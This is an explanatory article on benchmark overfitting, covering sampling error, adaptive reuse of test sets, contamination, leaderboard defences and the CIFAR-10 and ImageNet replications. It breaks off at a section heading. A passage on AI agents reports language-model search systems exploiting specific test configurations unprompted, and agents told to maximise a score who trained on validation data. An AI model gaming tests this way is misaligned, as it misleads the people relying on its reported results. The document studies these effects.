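# Benchmark overfitting and the failure of tuned machine-learning systems on new data

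## What a test score is meant to show and how it can mislead

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that names the object in a photograph, engineers collect photographs with the right answers attached and adjust a model, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, until its outputs match those answers. Users want to know how often the finished system will be right on photographs its builders never had. The usual evidence is a test score, the system's result on examples that the builders kept out of training.

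Many published test scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with scoring rules that researchers use to compare systems. Two of the best known are ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. Both date from the late 2000s, and researchers have reused them heavily since. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, each involving an unknown number of unpublished trials. Hardt also notes that machine-learning researchers put test sets online, although statisticians had advised keeping them locked away.

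A system can do worse on new data than on a benchmark even when its benchmark score was fair. The score may also have been partly due to luck, or to somebody choosing the system because it scored well. The drop looks the same in each case, but the cases call for different checks.

### Training, validation and test sets

Builders usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and especially to choose hyperparameters. These are settings that the builder fixes before training starts, such as the number of passes through the data or the size of each adjustment to the model. The test set is for scoring the system, ideally once, after the builders have made all their choices.

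The separation matters because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise the answers to its training examples, so a good score on them is little evidence of how it will perform on new data. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately trained models on the test examples to see how high a score could go. Every model reached exactly 100% on two image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on three language tasks.

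Researchers often use the same examples for validation and testing. ImageNet's maintainers withhold the official test labels, so researchers report results on the validation set instead. The same happens with GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known systems whose developers picked the best version on a set of examples and then reported the score on that same set. The published code of several image models prints the word "test" next to validation results. Whether anyone used the examples to choose the system therefore matters more than whether the score is labeled "validation" or "test".

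### What the number measures

For tasks with one right answer per example, the usual score is accuracy, the share of examples that the system gets right. Speech recognition needs a different measure because the system's output may have too many or too few words. The standard measure is word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a human-written reference transcript. A lower WER is better.

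$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{wrong} + \text{missing} + \text{added}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

Suppose a speaker says "turn left at the old stone bridge" and the recogniser writes "turn left the cold stone bridge now". It has dropped "at", replaced "old" with "cold" and added "now". That makes three errors against seven reference words, a word error rate (WER) of 3/7, or about 43%. Because added words count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%. WER also counts all errors equally, so dropping "at" raises it as much as writing "right" for "left", although only the second error would send a driver the wrong way.

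A test score is meant to estimate population accuracy, the accuracy the system would have on unlimited data from the same source as the test set. "Source" here includes the website or microphone the examples came from, as well as when they were collected, who labelled them and which ones the collectors discarded.

A test score estimates population accuracy for the same reason that an opinion poll estimates a vote. If the examples are a random draw from the source, and the system has had no contact with them, the share of right answers in the draw will be close to the share in the source, with no systematic error in either direction. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for this inference: the test data must be independent of the systems under test, the examples must be independent draws from one unchanging source, and there must be enough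 of them. When all three hold, the score is a sound estimate of performance on that source. Estimating performance on any other source requires further assumptions.

### Sampling error

A finite test set can happen to contain slightly too many easy or hard examples. If a system has population accuracy $a$ and the test set has $n$ independent examples, the typical size of this error (the standard error) is

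$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either side of the score. If one could repeat the draw many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the population accuracy. The formula gives its largest value at $a = 0.5$. With 10,000 examples that is half a percentage point, so the interval is at most about one point either way. At 95% accuracy it shrinks to about 0.4 points. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, give the same one-point bound from an exact calculation, and show that even at 99.99% confidence the interval stays within two points. A larger fall on a new test set of that size is therefore very unlikely to be bad luck.

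Scores from smaller test sets are less certain. With only 100 examples, the confidence interval can extend ten percentage points either side of the score, and halving the interval takes four times as many examples.

The width of the interval around a test score should depend on the number of independent examples, which may be far smaller than the number of rows in the file. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition with about 4,000 test examples, all of them brain recordings from seven people. A system that does well on some of a person's recordings will probably do well on most of the others, so the formula with $n = 4{,}000$ would give an interval much too narrow for any claim about an eighth person. Speech test sets have the same problem when a few speakers supply most of the words.

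When two systems are compared on the same test set, only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. Suppose one system gets 40 more examples right than the other out of 10,000, a lead of 0.4 percentage points. If there are 400 such examples, the standard error of the lead is about 20 examples, and the lead is probably real. If there are 1,600, the standard error is about 40, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

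### Splitting a fall into three parts

Suppose a system scores 94.0% on its old test set and 88.1% on a new one. Recht and colleagues divide such a difference into three parts. They work with error rates; in accuracies the formula reads

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

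Here $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ are the scores on the old and new test sets, and $A_D$ and $A_{D'}$ are the population accuracies on the sources of those two sets, meaning the accuracies the system would achieve on unlimited data. The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old score exceeds the population accuracy on the old source. The distribution gap is the difference in population accuracy between the two sources. The last term, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, is the random sampling error in the new test set.

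The formula holds whatever the cause of the fall, because the middle quantities cancel. But we cannot tell the cause from the two scores alone. In the invented case above, where the score fell from 94.0% to 88.1%, the population accuracies might be 93.2% on the old source and 88.5% on the new one. The fall of 5.9 points then splits into 0.8 for the adaptivity gap, 4.7 for the distribution gap and 0.4 for sampling error, which would mean that the system was nearly as good as its original score and the new data were harder. If the population accuracy on the old source were instead 89.0%, the split would be 5.0, 0.5 and 0.4, and the original score would have overstated the system's accuracy on that source by 5 points.

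The formula's adaptivity gap also includes random sampling error from the old test set, so a gap of half a point may involve no adaptation at all.

If the new examples are drawn at random from the same source as the old ones, the distribution gap is zero, and any fall in score beyond sampling error must come from the adaptivity gap. Someone has to have set such examples aside in advance, though, and Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, so they had to rebuild the test sets by hand. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) applies the same decomposition to systems that answer questions about a passage of text.

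### Different failures under one name

Roelofs and colleagues observe that people often use "overfitting" to mean any unwanted drop in a model's performance. Used this way, the term covers at least five different things.

Ordinary overfitting concerns the training data. *Overfitting*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a learner that relies on regularities found in the training examples but absent from the test examples or from the world. Its example is a website meant to list the restaurants that future diners will like best, based on ratings of one to five stars. If the site ranks restaurants by average rating, one with a single five-star review will place above one with 400 reviews averaging 4.7, even though a single review says little about the food. In a trained model, this kind of overfitting shows up as a training score well above the test score.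 The test score is low but still a fair estimate of performance on new data, so readers who rely on it rather than the training score are not misled.

Adaptive overfitting occurs when a test score exceeds population accuracy because someone made choices by looking at that test set. Fregonara and colleagues write a score as the sum of the system's population accuracy and an accidental bias from the particular sample. Whoever picks the highest score picks partly for high accuracy and partly for a lucky bias. If a team has 30 versions of a system, all with a population accuracy of 90%, and tests them on 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.3 points. The best of 30 independent draws averages about two standard errors above the mean, so the team would report roughly 90.6%. With 400 test examples, it would report about 93%. Real versions of one system tend to fail on the same examples, which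 makes the inflation smaller than this. The choices can also come from outside the team, because researchers who copy a design that did well in earlier papers inherit the choices other people made on the same test set.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. It can happen without anyone looking at a score, because developers train language models on text gathered in bulk from the web, where published test sets can be found. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a wider problem. Outsiders neither know nor control what data such a model was trained on, and a worse model may have "crammed better for the test" by training on material similar to it, which makes even the ranking of models less reliable. In the three-part formula, contamination inflates the first term, as adaptive overfitting does, but it can inflate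 it far more, and the models that memorised their test sets are the extreme case.

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it meets later. The inputs may change, as when a recogniser built on studio recordings has to handle telephone calls. The relationship between inputs and correct answers may also change. Shift can occur simply because time passes. Recht and colleagues note that the look of cars and mobile phones changed a good deal in the decade after ImageNet's makers gathered their pictures. A test on data that differs systematically from the training data is called an out-of-distribution test. Shift does not always lower a score, since the new data may be easier. When a score does fall, that does not prove anyone did anything wrong, because the new data may be harder for people too, as blurred photographs are.

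A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in one dataset but is not part of the task. If nearly every cow in a collection of images stands on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass. Unlike the patterns learned in ordinary overfitting, a shortcut also works on the test set, because the same collectors gathered both sets in the same way. The test score then correctly estimates accuracy on data from that source, but it is a poor guide to accuracy on cows on beaches. Distribution shift and shortcuts can both contribute to a drop in accuracy, since the system's reliance on a shortcut determines how much a given change in the data will hurt.

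Benjamin Recht, a co-author of the ImageNet replication, divides overfitting more coarsely into three kinds. Statistical overfitting is the error that comes from judging on a finite sample. Adaptive overfitting comes from looking at the test set too often, and leads to poor results on a new sample from the same source. Contextual overfitting occurs when the new data differ in some way from the training data. The three kinds correspond fairly well to the terms of the formula, but contextual overfitting covers both shift and shortcuts, and contamination doesn't clearly fit any of them. It is closest to adaptive overfitting, because in both cases the system is no longer independent of the test set.

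Recht argues that adaptive overfitting is very hard to produce in practice, and that performance on new data can't be predicted from benchmarks. The second claim seems too strong unless it refers only to the scores and not to how models rank. Hardt reports that model rankings in the ImageNet era carried over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while accuracies did not. Benchmarks are therefore more useful for picking the better of two image classifiers than for establishing that an error rate will stay under 5%.

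The table below treats each cause separately, although a real drop in score often has several. A "fresh sample" is a set of new examples, collected in the same way as the old test set, that neither the system nor its developers have seen. For a language model, this excludes anything that was already on the web when the developers collected their training text. A drop on a fresh sample suggests adaptive overfitting or contamination, and searching the training data can help to distinguish them. If the score holds on the fresh sample but drops on other data, the next step is to find out how that data differs and what the system was relying on. Fresh samples are hard to collect because even a small difference in how people select the examples is a distribution shift.

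| Cause | Fresh sample from the same source | Data from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Score moves up or down, usually within the interval | Same random movement, on top of any other change |
| Ordinary overfitting to training data | No further fall; the training score was already well above the test score | Score stays poor; no extra fall from this cause alone |
| Adaptive overfitting | Score falls, most for systems that owe most to choices made on the old test set | Score falls by a similar amount, plus the effect of any shift |
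| Contamination | Score falls, because the system has not seen these answers | Score falls, unless this data was in the training set too |
| Distribution shift | No fall | Score usually falls, but rises if the new data is easier |
| Shortcut | No fall, because the shortcut still works | Score falls where the shortcut is missing or misleading, and holds where the new source shares it |

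## Measuring how much repeated use has inflated a test score

How much adaptive overfitting inflates a test score depends on the number of attempts, the size of the test set, and how developers use the scores between attempts.

### What luck and feedback can do

Suppose 1,000 programs each sort photographs into cats and dogs by tossing a coin. Each has a population accuracy of 50%. On a test set of 1,000 examples, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of 1,000 independent scores is on average about 3.2 standard errors above the mean. The best program therefore scores about 55%. On 10,000 examples, it would score about 51.6%. Adding more programs raises the best score only slightly, and the best of a million would score about 57.7% on the smaller test set.

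Picking the winner uses one score and throws away the other 999. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses far more of them. It works on competitions where the organisers hide the test labels but report a score for each submission. A slightly stronger version for two-class tasks goes like this:

1. Submit random labels for the whole test set, and note the score. Repeat this many times.
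2. Keep every set of labels that scored above 50%. Flip every label in the sets that scored below 50%, so that a set with 48% right becomes one with 52% right.
3. For each example, take a majority vote over all the sets, and submit the result.

With 1,000 examples, a random set of labels scores on average about 1.3 points away from 50%. Flipping the labels in every set that scores below half brings the average score to about 51.3%. On any one example, 400 such sets give about 205 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority vote is right about 69% of the time. Blum and Hardt's version discards the sets that score below half instead of flipping them, which would give about 64%. The best single set out of the 400 would score just under 55%.

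For $k$ random submissions and $n$ examples, the expected score of the flipping version is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table compares the two strategies for 1,000 submissions, all at a population accuracy of 50%.

| Test examples | Best of 1,000 random submissions | Majority vote over 1,000 random submissions |
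|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% |
| 10,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 50,000 | 50.7% | 54.5% |

The vote is still right only half the time on new examples, because the attacker has learned nothing about cats or dogs. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels and used 4,000 of them to compute the public score. The attack raised the score on those 4,000, but accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

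Few people would carry out this attack by accident. But Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that it resembles the common practice of combining selected models into one system. A team that selects the models by test score is running a weak form of the attack.

### Guarantees for fixed and adaptive choices

If developers fix all $k$ systems before seeing any score, a standard bound limits the damage. Blum and Hardt state it as

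$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The exponential part limits how far one average over $n$ independent examples can stray from its true value. The factor $k$ comes from adding up that risk over all the systems. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for the error gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 examples, the error is at most 1.4 points for one system, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. Because the bound depends on $k$ only through a logarithm, one test set can be used for a great many attempts of this kind.

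When developers look at earlier scores before choosing the next system, the bound has to count every system they might have tried had the scores come out differently, not just the $k$ they did try. Mania and colleagues count these systems by noting that a score on $n$ examples can take $n+1$ values, so after $k-1$ scores there are up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ candidates for the next system. With this number in place of $k$, the error bound grows as $\sqrt{k \ln n / n}$. For 1,000 attempts on 10,000 examples, the bound is 68 points, which is too large to be useful.

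A better proof could not tighten this bound much, because the majority vote inflates a score in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ while $k$ is small compared with $n$. Any guarantee that covers every way of using exact scores must allow for that inflation. A tighter guarantee requires either restricting what developers learn or making an assumption about how they behave.

### Revealing less than the full score

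Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, tried to protect its public rankings by limiting how often entrants could submit and rounding scores. Blum and Hardt show that Kaggle's rounding, to the fifth decimal place, was far too fine to help. It would have to be coarser than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 examples.

Their alternative, the Ladder, gives an entrant a new score only when a submission beats that entrant's previous best by a margin $\eta$. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

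1. Store the best error rate shown so far, $R$. At the start, $R$ is infinite.
2. Compute the error rate of the new submission.
3. If it is below $R - \eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and store the result as the new $R$.
4. Otherwise leave $R$ as it was.
5. Show the entrant $R$ in either case.

If the margin is one percentage point and four submissions have error rates of 20.0%, 19.6%, 18.7% and 18.2%, the entrant sees 20%, 20%, 19% and 19%. The second submission was slightly better than the first and the fourth slightly better than the third, but the entrant learns only that neither gain reached the margin.

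This weakens the majority-vote attack by limiting what the attacker learns. Among 400 random submissions, a new record occurs only six or seven times on average, even with no margin, so the attacker gets a handful of useful label sets instead of 400. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the displayed best score stays below a bound that shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$ and grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The drawback is that ten times as many examples only roughly halve the bound. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate to $n^{-0.4}$ by adding randomness.

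The guarantee covers the best score so far, and entrants get no estimate for their weaker submissions. It also depends on each entrant using one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples required for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

Choosing the margin in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that uses the data to set it to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They ran this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary competition, but not that it helps, because little overfitting had occurred in this one.

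*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, or test set, that analysts can access only through a program. An analyst who has the training data submits a system, and the program compares the system's accuracy on the two sets. If the accuracies differ by less than a threshold, say one point plus some random noise, the program returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the test accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The program stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

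If a system scores 90.0% on the training set and 89.6% on the test set, the analyst would get the answer 90.0%, which doesn't count against the limit on noisy answers. If it scores 95% and 90%, the analyst might get 90.3%, which is the test score plus noise, and would have one fewer noisy answer left. The use of noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics while limiting how much any one record can affect them. If no single example has much influence on the answers, an analyst cannot use them to fit individual examples.

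The program can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the test set, provided that the number of failed comparisons grows more slowly than the square of that size. It needs more examples than a test with fixed choices, by a factor of roughly the square root of the budget. The scheme suits methods whose training scores are close to their true performance. A large neural network that has memorised its training set would fail the comparison every time and quickly use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues' proof allows any other first estimate to replace the training score, so a separate validation set could be used instead.

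### What happened in 120 competitions

In every competition, Kaggle divides the test examples into a public split and a private split, which serves as a fresh sample from the same source. It shuffles all the test examples, releases them without labels, and asks entrants to label them all. During the competition, entrants see only their score on the public split, and they don't know which examples belong to it. Kaggle reveals the private scores at the end and uses them to pick the winner. When the split is random, the public score minus the private score estimates the adaptivity gap, subject to sampling error.

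Roelofs and colleagues used this difference to study 120 classification competitions, nearly all with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by accuracy, because they could calculate sampling error for those from the published totals.

In 33 of the 34 competitions, when every submission's public accuracy was plotted against its private accuracy, the points lay close to the line where the two scores are equal. If entrants had overfitted heavily, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled.

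Next they kept only the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, where overfitting should be worst. In two of the four largest competitions, these submissions still followed the line. In the other two, they were about one point off it. Public scores were too high in a contest to predict insurance purchases for Allstate, and too low in a speech-recognition contest. The Allstate contest had 59,657 public examples and more than twice as many private ones, so a one-point gap is about four standard errors and probably not due to chance.

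The third analysis compared each gap with a null model that assumes no overfitting. The model randomly divides a submission's right and wrong answers on the whole test set into public and private splits of the original sizes. The p-value is the probability that this random division produces a gap at least as large as the real one. Without overfitting, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but most of the large competitions had too many small ones. The top submissions had the smallest p-values and each team's first submission had the largest, as one would expect if entrants were adapting to the public split.

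With nearly 200,000 test examples, this test is so sensitive that even a trivial gap produces a small p-value. The null model also uses a new split for each submission, although all submissions actually share one, so a group of similar submissions can all get small p-values from the same chance variation. The three analyses together suggest that some adaptive overfitting occurred and that its effect was usually less than one point of accuracy.

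Five of the 34 competitions had larger average gaps. One, on detecting floor surfaces from robot data, did not have a properly random split. The others had very little data in at least one split: a public split of 90 examples, private splits of 209 and 100, and brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these gaps as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, but call for more research before treating this as a rule.

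Small gaps between public and private scores can still change which system ranks higher. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares the two scores for entries in a Kaggle competition. The author's best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored 0.844 on the public split, while a shared model that scored 0.856 on the public split fell to 0.832 on the private one. Choosing between them by public score would have meant dropping the better system. Such reversals don't prove overfitting, since sampling error alone can reorder entries whose scores are close.

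Roelofs and colleagues even question whether limits on test reuse make results more reliable. Their data can't settle the question, because entrants knew that hidden examples would decide the winner and Kaggle restricted how often they could submit. The competitions show that overfitting is mild under those conditions, which many research benchmarks lack.

### Why the effect is usually small

Blum and Hardt suggest that developers themselves limit the feedback they use. A researcher who ignores small differences and asks only whether a new system clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder algorithm. This explanation depends entirely on developers' habits, and it fails for anyone who uses every decimal of every score, as the majority-vote attack does.

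Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the models. They measured how often each pair of 66 ImageNet classifiers was both right or both wrong on an image. The average was 85%, against the 62% expected from their accuracies if they made mistakes independently. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so about a third of the test set did not distinguish between them. The chance selection of test images raises or lowers similar models' scores largely together, so the best of many similar scores is less inflated than the best of many independent ones.

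By the usual calculation, 257,397 models of typical accuracy, all fixed in advance, could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of its true value. Accounting for the similarity of the models' predictions raises that number about fourfold. In an automated search over CIFAR-10 network designs, where pairs of models agreed on 97.5% of images, it raised the number of models ten- to twelvefold.

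These gains make scores only slightly more accurate. The error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, so being able to test four times as many models corresponds to a small reduction in error. Mania and colleagues extend their bound to adaptive choices, but only if a small collection of models can represent every model the developer might have tried. They did not establish that real research meets this condition. Similarity between models clearly reduces inflation, but it has not been enough to explain the gap between the alarming adaptive bound and the Kaggle results.

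The number of classes also affects how quickly repeated use can inflate a score. A submitter can learn a lot about the labels from each score in a two-class task, where a random guess is right half the time, but much less in a task with 1,000 classes, where a random guess is almost always wrong. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove that in the worst case the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

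The researchers then tried to inflate a score on ImageNet as much as they could. They started from a model with about 75% accuracy, concentrated on the images where it was least confident, and voted only among its top few guesses for each. With 5,000 submissions they gained about three percentage points. The majority vote on a two-class test set of the same size would gain about ten. Having many classes protects a test set less when an attacker already has a good model, because choosing between the model's top two guesses is nearly a two-class problem. This protection also can't explain the whole Kaggle result. Forty of the 120 competitions used AUC, a measure usually used for two-class tasks, and most of those also showed little sign of overfitting.

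Successful systems may also be simple to describe. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) ask how much information an expert who has been asleep since the test set was made would need to rebuild the model. If a short description is enough, the model can't contain much that is specific to the test set, because the number of short descriptions is limited and the bound for fixed choices applies to the full list of them.

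Repeated use can still inflate scores on a very small test set. The ARC Prize, a competition on abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If 10,000 independent systems each had a population accuracy of 50%, the best would score about 69% on 100 tasks. Real entries resemble each other, so the true inflation was surely lower, but the organisers acknowledged the risk.

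A 2025 competition for AI agents shows how unstable such scores can be. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that one entry with the top public planning score of 72.73 lost about nine points on the private test, and others lost 18 or more. Another rose from 45.45 to 63.64. The paper attributes the drops to strategies that fitted the public tasks. But the scores move in steps of about nine points, as they would with 11 tasks. The standard error would then be about 15 points, so luck could account for much of the change.

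### When software does the searching

A program can try hundreds of systems in a day and react to the smallest change in score, so human habits no longer protect against overfitting. The simplest case is automatic hyperparameter tuning. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed large collections of tuning runs and found that selecting settings by validation score often led to a worse choice on new data. The loss was usually small, but the tuned settings sometimes did worse than the defaults.

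Since then, researchers have tested AI agents that write the training code, run the experiment, read the score and decide what to try next. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave this job to agents built on Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. The agents worked on eight datasets covering images, text and tables, for up to several hundred rounds each. They saw only their validation scores, while the researchers also tracked accuracy on a separate set of examples. The validation scores stayed close to that accuracy on all eight datasets.

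The experiment also tested two of the explanations above. In one part, the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. They did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. In the other part, a second agent tried to reproduce each improvement from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), without access to the validation set. It came within 5% of the original performance, or exceeded it, in 38 of 41 cases. Both results support the idea that good strategies depend on little information from the test set.

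Yes-or-no feedback also makes it possible to guarantee a maximum error, because one can count the possible sequences of answers. With 5,000 validation examples and up to 50 attempts, Bertran and colleagues' basic formula limits the error to 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points after the seventh improvement. A more precise calculation gave tighter limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. The actual gaps were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

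To check that their method could detect overfitting, the researchers deliberately caused it by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. Many agents then trained on those examples. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The short-description test flagged all 38 and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. Because this kind of overfitting is blatant, the test's success is little evidence of whether it would catch a half-point gain from hundreds of small choices.

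Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, reached a similar conclusion about longer searches in *AIRA2* (2026). Earlier researchers had found that agents got worse if they searched for too long, and had blamed overfitting. The team ran agents on 30 past Kaggle competitions and compared two ways of scoring them. When agents split the data and reported their own scores, their average percentile rank among human entrants was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When a separate program scored every attempt on the same hidden labels, the average rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period.

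Choosing the final system by its score on those hidden labels worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on a set the search had never used. If the agents had been overfitting to the hidden labels, this should have given poor results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to unreliable scoring, including lucky data splits and bugs that produced perfect scores. They add that overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

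Results are less reassuring when agents evolve programs against a fixed set of test cases. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) rescored programs that such systems had written for programming contests, using the contests' private tests. On one problem, the system OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points over its starting program, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Across the 30 runs, the choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of system. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading language models used in this kind of search wrote programs that exploited the particular test configurations, although nobody had prompted them to cheat.

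Repeated use of a test matters more for agents that modify themselves, because each accepted change becomes the basis for the next. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes REUSE, a method in which the agent learns only whether a change was accepted. The method divides a fixed allowance for error among all possible sequences of decisions, so the statistical guarantee covers the whole run. As with the Ladder, that guarantee applies only if the agent has no other way to learn about the test examples.

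## Rebuilding the test set from the same source

Kaggle can compare public and private scores because it sets examples aside before a competition starts. For older benchmarks without such a reserve, the nearest substitute is a replication of the test set. Researchers repeat the procedure that produced the old test set and score existing models on the result:

1. Return to the source of the old examples and collect new ones from the same period, or as close to it as possible.
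2. Give annotators the same labelling task with the same instructions.
3. Filter the results by the old rules, and remove anything that nearly duplicates an old example.
4. Run the existing models, unchanged, on both sets.

The collectors must complete the first three steps without using the models. If they knew which candidates the models got right, this could affect which ones they kept, and the new set would no longer be independent of the models being tested.

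### Copying CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best-known replications are the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets that Recht and colleagues built.

The makers of CIFAR-10 took its pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million very small pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Recht and colleagues found each CIFAR-10 picture in Tiny Images to recover its noun. They needed the nouns because some are much more common than others within a class. The most common noun in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One researcher followed the instructions given to the original student labellers and chose about 9,000 candidates. A second did the original research team's job of removing unclear pictures. Recht and colleagues then drew 2,000 images from the rest, keeping the nouns in nearly the same proportions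 as in CIFAR-10.

For ImageNet, the team modelled the new test set on the validation set, whose images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They searched Flickr for the same class names, but used photographs from the one or two years after the original collection ended. ImageNet's makers might already have used up the good photographs from their own period, and near-duplicates of the old images would have been hard to spot. The team also sorted the search results by upload date instead of relevance, because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet and so favour photographs that such models recognise.

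The searches produced 208,145 candidates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected the ones that showed a named class. At least ten workers judged each photograph. Every grid included some of the original validation images, so the team could measure how often the same workers selected those.

The team then sampled ten photographs per class, checked all 10,000 by hand and replaced the unsuitable ones, repeating this 33 times until nothing changed. At one stage about half of the great white sharks were museum models or statues, many more than in the original set, so the team replaced some with photographs of live sharks. Such judgements improve a replication, but they also show that building a dataset involves many small decisions that no published description records. The team released the new sets as CIFAR-10.1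 and ImageNetV2.

### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by about 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could produce. The table gives some examples.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Fall (points) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
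| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

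The rankings hardly changed, and none of the 34 CIFAR-10 models moved more than four places. This is the pattern Hardt described, in which rankings carry over to new data better than accuracies do. The best CIFAR-10 model kept its first place, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% on the old images to 4.5% on the new ones. On ImageNet, researchers also use a more lenient score that counts an answer as correct if the right class is among a model's top five guesses. The best model's score on this measure fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

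When the team plotted new accuracy against old, the points lay close to a straight line on both benchmarks (the next section discusses why). In percentages, the fitted lines are

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

The 95% intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. On the CIFAR-10 line, a model with 90% accuracy on the old test set scores about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% scores about 88%.

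### What the slope says about adaptive overfitting

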